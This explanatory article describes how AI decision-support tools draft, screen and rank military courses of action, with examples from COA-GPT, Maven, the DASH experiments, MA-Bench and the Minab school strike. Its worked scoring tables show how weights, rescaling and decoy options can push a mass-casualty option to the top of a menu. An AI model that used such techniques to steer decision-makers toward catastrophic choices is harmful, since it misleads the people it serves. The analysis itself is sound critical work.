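# How AI decision-support tools present and rank options for high-stakes government decisions

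## What is a course of action, and how do governments put options before a leader?

AI decision-support tools help officials and commanders decide what to do. Some summarise intelligence reports or pick out vehicles in satellite images. Others draft possible plans, rate them and present them to the person who has to choose. Armed forces have shown the strongest interest, and some of the choices they face could kill very large numbers of people.

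A course of action (COA in military shorthand) is a distinct plan that would accomplish a given task, one of several a decision-maker can choose between. A menu is the set of courses of action that reaches the decision-maker, including its order, labels and supporting information. It can be a slide deck, a two-page memorandum or a list on a screen. A catastrophic option is a course of action that would probably kill people on a mass scale, or have a material chance of doing so. Any use of nuclear weapons counts as a catastrophic option.

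A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision but leaves the choice to a human. Such systems are older than AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a fixed rule, so the same input always yields the same answer. Newer systems learn from large volumes of data, and some use language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, including plans and recommendations. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decision support from physical control. Software that guides a missile in the last seconds of its flight is not decision support, because nobody uses its output to make a decision. The paper lists uses that vendors and officials have proposed, including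 drafting courses of action, challenging those drafts to find their weak points, and forecasting each one's chance of success.

Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word "support" because everyone else uses it, but they warn that it implies a benefit. A tool can also weaken the judgement of the person it is meant to help.

### How a military staff builds a menu

Military staffs had a method for developing options long before they had software to help. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 5-0, Planning* sets out seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis and wargaming, COA comparison, COA approval, and writing plans and orders. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) follows nearly the same sequence. To see what happens at each step, suppose a commander receives an order to keep a blockaded island supplied for sixty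 days.

The staff begins by working out what the order demands, what forces are available and what higher headquarters has ruled out. US joint doctrine distinguishes a constraint, something the commander must do, from a restraint, something the commander must not do. If the government has forbidden strikes on the enemy's mainland, for example, the staff applies that restraint at this stage and does not draw up plans that depend on such strikes.

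Next the staff drafts options. For the island these might be escorted convoys, an airlift by night, and an attack on the blockading ships. In the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, the commander sees a rough version of each option, a sketch map with a short narrative, before the staff refines it. The commander also gives guidance for the war game and the criteria for judging the options, and so has already influenced the options at several points before choosing one.

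The staff then war-games each option. One officer, usually from intelligence, plays the enemy. The staff states its move, the enemy player answers, and the staff responds. This repeats until they have played the plan through or it has failed. Under US doctrine, staffs test each option against the enemy's most likely behaviour and, if time permits, the most dangerous. They record losses, delays and the points at which the commander would have to make a new decision. They are supposed to war-game every option before comparing them.

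Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated, and that commanders receive them anyway as an aid to thinking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no system can fully remove.

The staff then compares the options, often in a matrix that scores each against every criterion, and recommends one. The commander can accept the recommendation, change it, choose another option, merge two, or tell the staff to start again.

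Officers learn this skill through practice. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026) takes students through the seven steps in nine days of classes, using an invented crisis in the South China Sea. Later in the course, students brief options to an instructor who plays the commander, and run a plan in a simulation for two days before recommending changes to it.

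### The five screening tests

A draft course of action has to pass five tests before it is included among the leader's options. The Marine Corps Association describes each test in one line. The table presents each description as a question and shows how it applies to the island.

| Test | What the staff asks | A supply plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Does it accomplish the task and its purpose? | A single convoy carrying ten days of food |
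| Feasible | Are there enough time, space and resources? | An airlift needing twice the aircraft the commander has |
| Acceptable | Is it worth the cost? | A convoy that would lose most of its ships |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ from the other options? | The same convoy with two more escorts |
| Complete | Does it address all the tasks? | A convoy with no means of unloading |

Joint Publication 5-0, the main US manual for planning across the services, uses "adequate" where the Army and the Marines use "suitable". Its 2020 edition has the same five tests, but the Air Command and Staff College now assigns an edition dated 1 July 2025. The Marines apply the tests while still drafting options, whereas NATO validates options after the analysis and wargaming stage, alongside comparison.

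Whether a catastrophic option passes screening depends almost entirely on the test of acceptability. A nuclear strike on the blockading fleet could pass the other four tests, because it might well break the blockade, the weapons exist, it differs from every other option, and a competent staff could write it out in full. Under the 2020 glossary, an acceptable plan must be proportional, worth the cost, consistent with the law of war, and supportable both militarily and politically. Consistency with the law is a hard constraint, which removes an option whatever its other merits, whereas "worth the cost" involves weighing, so a large enough expected gain can satisfy it.

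The tests also tend to exclude inaction. If the order is to supply the island, waiting a month while diplomats talk fails the first test by definition. A president who regards waiting as a real choice may therefore still receive a list of military options that contains only operations. Civil practice can differ. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for appraising public spending, has officials include "business as usual" on the shortlist as a benchmark.

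None of this binds a commander as a statute would. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as "paramount in all situations".

### Option papers, and the people who draft them

The Pentagon's 2017 revision of *Joint Planning*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning manual, added a requirement that regional and functional commands provide "multiple feasible options" to inform decisions by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense. It also directed planners to identify operational and strategic risk for decision-makers.

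Political leaders usually see these options in an option paper, a short document that states the question, lists the possible answers, gives arguments for and against each, and often ends with a recommendation. In Washington, committees of officials from several departments argue over the draft. The national security adviser's staff then typically controls the final version and its cover note, which a busy president may read more closely than the paper. Advisers also give their own views in meetings.

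The drafter's influence comes from the leader's lack of time. A president cannot check whether a list of options is complete, and seldom knows what someone has removed from it. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, described in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) a standard trick in which a department places the option it wants between two absurd ones. In his joking example, the choices were nuclear war, present policy and surrender. The first and last are decoy options, which make another option on the list look more attractive. But a leader may choose a decoy, as press accounts suggest happened when the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

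Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010) gives a fuller example. In the autumn of 2009, Barack Obama asked for options on troop levels in Afghanistan. By Woodward's account, the military brought him four, which did not meet doctrine's tests that options be feasible and distinguishable. Two were nowhere near feasible, and the other two were variations on the same proposal for 40,000 more troops. Obama complained that he had received only one option. Woodward also reports that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Mike Mullen, did not want to send the White House a smaller plan for about 20,000 troops, which his deputy, James Cartwright, had worked on. Cartwright refused to withhold it. This is a journalist's reconstruction from interviews with people who had positions to defend, but it shows how much officials can dispute the options before the leader sees them.

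In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy he called "multiple advocacy". Advisers who disagree would each argue their own option before the president, and a neutral custodian would make sure the weaker side had the staff and information to make its case. George accepted that the method needs time for debate, which is scarce in a fast-moving crisis.

### The nuclear menu

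The US president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no law requires anyone else to agree. The president would normally choose from options that US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, has prepared in advance, following written guidance from the president and the Secretary of Defense. A military aide carries summaries of these options in a briefcase known as the "football". In an emergency, the president would confer with senior advisers, hear the options, choose one, and confirm his or her identity with codes from a card. If enemy missiles were already in flight, this conversation might last a few minutes. Robert Patterson, who carried the briefcase for Bill Clinton, compared the document inside to a Denny's breakfast menu. The first integrated war plan, in force from 1961, offered little beyond one enormous attack on the Soviet Union,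 China and their allies. Later presidents asked for smaller options so that they would not have to choose between such an attack and nothing, but critics have long argued that smaller options are easier for a president to choose.

Military lawyers review the prepared options against the law of armed conflict before any crisis begins. An officer ordered to carry out one of these options therefore has reason to presume it lawful, although the review cannot settle whether the strike would be lawful in the circumstances of the day. A strike the president improvised would lack even that review. The main legal safeguard also works largely by changing the options. John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that if the president gave him an illegal order, he would say so and then come up with legal options. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, likewise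 expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

### What a tool can do to a menu

Software used in this process can shape a list of options in three ways, all of which human drafters already use. It can choose what is on the list, the power Mullen and Cartwright fought over. It can order the options, by score or by position on the screen. And it can describe them, deciding which drawbacks to state, in what words and with how much confidence. Description alone can mislead. Probasco and colleagues recall the story of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to march against the Persians and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He went to war and destroyed his own empire.

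Designers who worry about catastrophic options can treat them in three ways, which correspond roughly to these powers. They can exclude such options, so that the tool never proposes a nuclear strike, however well it might score. They can show them differently, for instance on a separate page that opens only on request, without a rank, or with the expected deaths listed before the military gain. Or they can flag them, leaving them in place but attaching a warning or requiring a second official to review them. A single tool can combine these treatments, for example by excluding nuclear use and flagging a conventional strike on a dam above a city.

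## How do AI tools produce the options?

A human staff usually drafts only a few courses of action, because writing and war-gaming each one takes time. Software can produce more in the same time. A language model can write a plan from a description of the mission, much as an officer would. A search program can arrange the same forces in thousands of ways, simulate each arrangement and keep the ones that do best. Game-theoretic methods also model an opponent looking for a strong reply. All of these methods rule out some actions before anyone sees the options, usually because the designer limited what the program can vary.

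### Language models: COA-GPT

The US Army Research Laboratory has published an unusually full account of how its planning assistant works, including the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to generate plans and tested them in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. They put everything the model needed for the task in the prompt rather than retraining the model.

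One part of the prompt stays the same for every mission. It gives the model the role of a commander's assistant and supplies short excerpts of doctrine on attack, defence and forms of manoeuvre. It also requires the model to give every friendly unit one of two orders, either to move to a point and attack whatever it meets on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit.

The staff then adds the mission. In the published test, the task was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side. The model received the coordinates of four bridges, along with the type and position of every unit on both sides. One version of the program also took a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

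The model returns a name for the plan, a short description of the strategy and an order for each unit, in a format the game can execute. The program draws the plan on a map. The commander can ask for changes in ordinary English, and the model rewrites the plan. Once the commander approves it, the program runs it in the simulator and reports the score and the losses on each side, whereas doctrine puts the war game before the commander's choice.

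The prompt also requires the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five screening tests that human staffs apply. The model therefore justifies its own plans, and nothing in the program checks whether the justifications are true. The fifth test, completeness, is reduced to whether every unit has an order.

The two permitted orders, both forms of attack, limit the options more than the doctrine does. The doctrine excerpts cover defence and withdrawal, but the model cannot order a unit to wait or hold fire, and it could imitate a withdrawal only by sending a unit to a point in the rear. A designer could exclude catastrophic options in the same way, by not giving the model any order that would carry them out.

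Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned by trial and error, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. Feedback raised the scores further, and the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's mean score. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did. The researchers suggest this was because each unit followed its first order to the end, while the human and the older programs could redirect units throughout the battle.

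The test was narrow in other ways. The researchers fixed the commander's feedback in advance and gave the same two instructions for every plan. One was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. Using the same feedback kept the comparison fair, but the instructions also gave the model part of a good plan. The enemy mostly defended fixed positions. Because the test prompt asked for a single course of action, the results don't show whether a set of COA-GPT's plans would give a commander a real choice.

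The Army has kept developing COA-GPT, and in July 2026 soldiers tried it at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin in California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap its components without rebuilding it. The Army hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. It published no figures on the quality of the plans, and it still describes COA-GPT as an experimental testbed.

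Other designers divide the work among several models. In *IFPV* (2026), separate agents find routes, analyse the situation, write the plan and validate it, and an adversarial simulation then tests the plan. Its designers wanted to fix faults they often saw when a single model wrote the plan in one step, including poor coordination and actions that units could not carry out. Compared with that approach, the system improved mission success by 19.4% and cut average operational cost by 41.7%.

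### Search and simulation

A search program needs a way to vary a plan and a way to rate the outcome, but it does not need to understand an order written in English. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program, built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The program helps a mechanized battalion decide where to place its platoons against an enemy force advancing across Rådmansö, near the town of Norrtälje.

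The researchers marked 14 places, which they call boxes, along the enemy's routes. A plan assigns each of the 16 platoons to a box. This allows up to 14^16 plans, or about 2 × 10^18, so the program cannot simulate them all.

1. It starts with 256 plans that a statistical method has spread across the whole range of possibilities.
2. It simulates each plan. Platoons drive to their boxes, fight any enemy they meet and lose strength according to tables from a US Army school. A formula turns the outcome into a single value.
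3. It makes new plans from old ones, and is 256 times as likely to draw on the best plan in the pool as on the worst. About 40% of the time it moves one platoon to a different box, usually a nearby one. Otherwise it uses a genetic algorithm, which in most cases combines two plans by taking each platoon's position from one or the other at random.
4. It simulates the new plans, adds them to the pool and discards the same number of the worst.
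5. It stops when 17 rounds in a row have put no new plan among the best 40.

With ten platoons, the program examines about 4,500 plans in seven or eight minutes on twelve processor cores. It can also show the best plans it has found before the search ends, which is useful to a commander who cannot wait.

Many of the best plans are near copies of one another, so Schubert and colleagues group similar plans and show the commander the best one in each group. This grouping serves the same purpose as the "distinguishable" test in doctrine, but uses a numerical measure of similarity instead of an officer's judgement. The researchers decided against showing only the top plan because a commander who can only accept or reject it may come to ignore the system.

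A varied list of options can still contain mostly bad ones. In this scenario, the smallest force that could stop the enemy was seven platoons. The program produced 51 groups of plans for that force, and only two groups contained a winning plan. The commander's display shows the ten best groups, so eight of the ten entries were losing plans. The display marks wins in blue and losses in red, but a tool that showed only ranks would have presented a losing plan as the third-best option.

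The simulated enemy platoons follow routes recorded in a 2003 demonstration, however the battle goes, so a plan may rank first because it suits an opponent who never changes course. The simulation also leaves out terrain and weather. The program can generate options only for where to put the friendly platoons, not for asking for reinforcements or giving up the ground.

### Planning against an opponent

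In game theory, the value of a move depends on the best reply to it. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to military plans with COA-Bench, a small test program that sets BLUE plans against RED ones. Each plan has an objective, assigned forces and a chain of actions, which can branch. For example, a reconnaissance flight might lead to either a strike or a withdrawal. The 50 scenarios are invented and range from maritime interdiction to a humanitarian evacuation.

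For each scenario, the program takes a BLUE plan, generates several RED plans and keeps the highest-scoring one. BLUE won 92% of simplified war games against a single RED plan and 82% against the best of eight. Its advantage score, where 0.5 means the two plans are equally good, fell from 0.516 against a single RED plan to 0.485 against the best of eight and 0.479 against the best of sixteen. A tool that tests each option against only one enemy response is therefore likely to overrate its options.

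Vidra and colleagues then used the same idea to improve BLUE's plans. Five programs, each with a speciality such as cyber operations or supply, proposed one plan each. RED programs attacked all five plans, and an adjudicating program chose two for revision and added measures against RED's strongest criticism. The adjudicator selected a revised plan in 76% of scenarios. However, the selected plans faced almost the same pressure from RED as the shortlist had. The difference was 0.002, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

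These experiments differ greatly from real planning. The programs assembled their plans by random sampling, and the researchers did not test a language model. The advantage score only compares the quality of the two plans, so RED's "best response" is its best plan in general and need not exploit any weakness in BLUE's. During development, the researchers found that a setting meant to change a scenario's framing had no effect on the plans. The fault would have made any test of framing show exactly zero effect, and they caught it only because the program recorded its settings, plans and scores separately.

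### What armed forces use

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is used much more widely than any of these research programs. Its main contractor is Palantir, an American data company. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published a detailed description of the system, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, based on official demonstrations, a journalist's interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

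Maven shows information from many sources on a single map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone images. A user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one and orders the attack from the same screen.

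Language models let users question the system in plain English. The model used so far has been Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic and the Pentagon now disagree over limits on its use. A former technology chief for the Maven program told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts develop possible courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also use the combined system to list targets by type, ranked by strategic importance.

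In Maven, a "course of action" specifies which unit should strike, from what direction and with which munitions. This is narrower than the staff plans described in military doctrine. Every option on the ranked list is a way to strike, though the user can still decide not to strike.

Most of the evidence for Maven's performance comes from people who built, bought or used it, and most of it concerns speed. According to CSIS, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That figure does not measure how many of the targets were the right ones. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. CSIS extrapolated its estimate of 80,000 current users from Palantir's claim about growth.

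According to Air Force Times, Bloomberg published Pentagon data in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figures.

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced another system, Agent Network. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders "clearly presented options" within seconds. The department says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology. The announcement does not explain how the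 agents generate options, how many options a commander sees, or in what order they appear.

Independent evidence on Agent Network is limited. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes a defence intelligence security official with no direct role in the program, who described great enthusiasm for agents across the department. The official also said that tracking how each agent performs is a major challenge.

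Thunderforge is closer to the staff planning that doctrine describes. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract to bring AI agents into planning for whole theatres of war. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The agents were meant to help staffs draft courses of action and test them in simulations. The announcement described what the buyer and seller intended but included no test results.

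Comparable work exists outside the United States, but less of it is public. NATO allies use Maven, and the Swedish search program remains a research project. In South Korea, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system that would cover the whole planning phase. A language model would read the operational plan, other models would combine text and images into a picture of the terrain and the enemy, and war-gaming models suited to each level of command would test the options. Two of the three authors work for the defence ministry and the state defence research agency, which suggests official interest, but the proposal is a design without results. The paper adds that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature other countries' systems are.

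### How good the options are

The US Air Force compared machine-made and human-made options in three experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams watched military crews at work, built tools for them, and then tested the crews with and without the tools. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first experiment, which lasted two weeks in April. The Air Force said afterwards that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

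The second experiment, in July, involved choosing the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's official release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, more than any commander could read, so something would have to shorten the list first.

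Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same program, gave reporters a more cautious account. He says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the tools generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, which made them harder for non-experts to catch. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also noted that the general's remarks contrasted with the press release.

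In the third experiment, in September, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain faced problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting navy ship. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that AI systems produced options in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. Human crews took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

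The comparison favours the machines in several ways, most of which the experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the crews under stress. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the 97% score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefing material so that its software could use them. The published figures also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance and omit the weaker tools' scores. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The results are good evidence that software can quickly draft workable tactical options from clean data, but they show much less about how it would perform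 in a real crisis, where the data are rarely clean.

Even a workable plan can rest on a poor reading of the order. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the order requires before drafting options. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge, so they have a commercial interest in planning software. However, the results are unfavorable to the models, and the researchers have released the scenarios, the models' answers and the grades.

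Each model received ten invented crises and had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words on each. Every crisis came with ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Planning experts had drawn up 1,257 pass-or-fail items covering what a good brief should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. In one scenario, the United States declares a no-fly zone to protect civilians in Cuba, while planners also have instructions to prepare for regime change. One item checks whether the brief recognises the tension between these two aims and keeps them separate. A staff that merged them could draft options for an invasion when its orders were to protect civilians.

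The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models in the main comparison, the pass rate for things a brief should contain fell as they required more thinking. It was 58% when a single document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer something no document stated. Giving models more compute for reasoning made little consistent difference.

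About 60% of the failures on required items were outright omissions. Fewer than 2% were clearly wrong or unsupported statements, although the method left 28% of failures unclassified. A decision-maker can question a false statement in a brief but will seldom notice an omission. The briefs also contained about four of the listed mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

Models did best on constraints and restraints, passing 72% of those items. Still, a model that misses a restraint, such as a government's ban on certain strikes, may draft options that violate it. Models did much worse at identifying the decisions a commander would face later (38%) and the information the commander would need before deciding (31%).

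The content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine briefs mid-sentence without any explanation, including every brief on one scenario. The researchers graded these briefs as they were, reasoning that a planning system that fails in two out of ten crises has a defect.

MA-Bench has no human baseline, so a model's score of 62% cannot be compared with the performance of a human staff. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with four trained planners about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately. Agreement was weakest on the listed mistakes, so the omission figures are more reliable than the counts of those mistakes.

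### Errors in the data: the Minab strike

A tool can generate its options correctly and still pass on an error in its data. Suppose a database lists a clinic as a headquarters. The software can compare three aircraft that could strike the building, and get the flying time, fuel and munitions right for each. All three options have the same wrong target, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

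On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Klare reports that more than 170 people died, most of them children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, but as of September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

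Outdated information appears to have been central to the attack on the school, which stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data was out of date, according to the preliminary inquiry as described by Just Security, a legal analysis site. A Chinese summary of American press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that American analysts had spotted the change of use by 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

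Accounts conflict on the software's role. According to the same Chinese summary, some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but in March officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed human error in wartime.

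The cause of the strike and any role AI played in it remain unsettled. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them by late October. The competing accounts point to different remedies. If staff trusted the software to catch stale information that it never checked, showing the age of the data beside each option might have helped. But another warning would probably have changed little if officials saw the existing ones and went ahead anyway.

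## How are the options scored and put in order?

Tools usually order options by weighted scoring, which rates each option on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. Maathuis and Ambtman (2025), in *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*, call it the most common technique for comparing military courses of action. The weights, the endpoints of each rating scale and the other options being compared all affect the order, and a commander looking at the final list may see none of these.

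### Weighted scoring

The formula for an option's score is

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the option's rating on one criterion, each w is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Because the formula adds, a high rating on one criterion can make up for a low rating on another. That is often reasonable, since a slightly slower plan may be worth having if it saves aircraft. But Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, warns that strength on some criteria can also conceal a severe shortfall on another.

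Suppose a staff is comparing two ways to break the blockade of an island. One is precision strikes on the blockading ships, and the other is a mass-casualty strike on the port city that supplies them. The staff rates each option from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. The figures are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Precision strikes | Mass-casualty strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military effect | 0.4 | 7 | 10 |
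| Speed | 0.3 | 7 | 10 |
| Own losses avoided | 0.2 | 6 | 8 |
| Civilian harm avoided | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.7** | **8.6** |

The mass-casualty strike ranks first despite the worst possible rating for civilian harm. That criterion has a weight of 0.1, so it can lower an option's score by at most one point out of ten, however many people the option would kill.

The staff could give civilian harm more weight and keep the other three weights in the same proportion to one another. On those three criteria, the precision strikes average 6.78 and the mass-casualty strike 9.56. If w is the weight on civilian harm, the two options tie when 6.78(1 − w) + 6w = 9.56(1 − w). The precision strikes would therefore rank above the mass-casualty strike only if civilian harm had more than about 32% of the total weight, which is over three times its original share.

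The rating scale can also hide large differences in the number of deaths. If a rating of 0 means "5,000 deaths or more", a strike that kills 5,000 people gets the same rating as one that kills 5 million. If a designer stretches the scale so that 0 means 5 million deaths and keeps it evenly spaced, a strike that kills 5,000 people gets 9.99 out of 10, almost the same as a strike that kills nobody. A logarithmic scale can separate all three cases, but it treats a rise from 10 deaths to 100 as equal to a rise from 100,000 to a million.

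Some staffs rank the options on each criterion instead of rating them, which discards even more information. In *6-16 Rank Comparison*, a Marine Corps University training page, the staff adds up each option's ranks, and the lowest total wins. A 2016 article in Army Chemical Review describes an Army version that adds weights. Without weights, the mass-casualty strike in the example comes first on three criteria and second on one, so it wins by 5 to 7. It loses one place for its extra deaths, the same as a plan would lose for being an hour slower. With weights, the order would reverse only if civilian harm carried more than half the total weight. Maathuis and Ambtman cite earlier research that found the same weakness in the military's weighted comparison, which could not capture how much better one option was than another.

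Software can also raise each rating to the power of its weight, then multiply the results instead of adding them. A zero on any criterion then makes the whole score zero, so the mass-casualty strike drops to last place. But if an analyst gave the strike just a 1 for civilian harm instead of a 0, it would score 7.6 against 6.7 and lead again.

Leaving a criterion out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. In the published description of Maven, for example, users compare strike assets by time, distance and fuel, so any risk to civilians has to be considered in another part of the decision.

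### Rescaling and rank reversal

Criteria usually come in different units, such as hours, aircraft and deaths, so software has to convert them to a common scale before adding them. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) lists several ways to do this. One of them, max-min normalization, uses the range of values on the menu:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

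For criteria where less is better, such as deaths, the numerator becomes the highest value minus the option's own value. The best option on each criterion gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so an option's score depends on which other options it is compared with.

In a second invented example, a staff drafts four options, A to D, and drops B because the aircraft it needs aren't available. The staff weights military effect at 0.4 and deaths avoided at 0.6, compares A with C, and then adds D to the comparison.

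| Option | Effect | Expected deaths | Score, A and C only | Score with D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 60 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| D | 100 | 1,000,000 | – | 0.40 |

When the tool compares only A and C, A gets full marks for deaths avoided and none for effect, and C gets the reverse, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding option D widens both scales. C's rating for deaths avoided rises from 0 to 0.999, because 1,000 deaths is almost the same as 100 on a scale that runs to a million. Its rating for effect falls from 1 to a third, because 60 is a third of the way from 40 to 100. C now leads A by 0.73 to 0.60. Adding D, which the tool ranks last, has moved C to the top of the commander's list, even though C would kill ten times as many people as A.

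If a tool rescales scores to the range of the options it is given, adding a weak option can change which of the serious ones comes first. This can happen unintentionally. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), by a retired US Army major who has taught military planning, describes staffs that habitually produce the one plan they were told to produce, along with two throwaways. An official could also add a throwaway on purpose. Kissinger's trick of surrounding the preferred option with absurd ones relied on the leader's psychology, but a throwaway could change this kind of tool's ranking through arithmetic alone.

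This kind of change in the order of the remaining options is called rank reversal. Belton and Gear began the systematic study of it in 1983, according to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025). They examined the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which derives weights and scores by comparing two items at a time. They showed that adding a near copy of an option, or an option that another one beat on every criterion, could change the order of the rest. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. That defence is hard to apply to option D, because the commander learns nothing new about whether A is better than C from the fact that someone could kill a million people.

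Changing the method does not remove the problem entirely. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) reports that some type of rank reversal occurs in almost every method that combines several criteria. In *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025), Cabral, Giarda and colleagues measured how often it occurs by running three tests on 27 combinations of method and data reproduced from 20 published methods.

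- They made each losing option slightly worse and checked whether the winner still won. It did in 96.3% of cases.
- They compared the options in pairs and looked for contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They found them in 14.8% of cases.
- They rebuilt the full ranking from the pairs and compared it with the original. The two differed in 48.1% of cases.

The high score on the first test is weak evidence that the tool handles catastrophic options well. The test makes an option worse only by about the size of the gap to the next one, so it never introduces anything as extreme as D. The third test would detect the problem, because A beats C and both beat D in pairwise comparisons, but C comes first when all the options are ranked together.

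Researchers disagree about whether rank reversal is a fault. Cabral and colleagues describe one camp that expects a reliable method to avoid it and another that sees it as a sign that the data never supported a firm order. Both views lead to similar practical advice for a commander, which is to put little trust in the top position if removing an option that nobody would choose changes the order.

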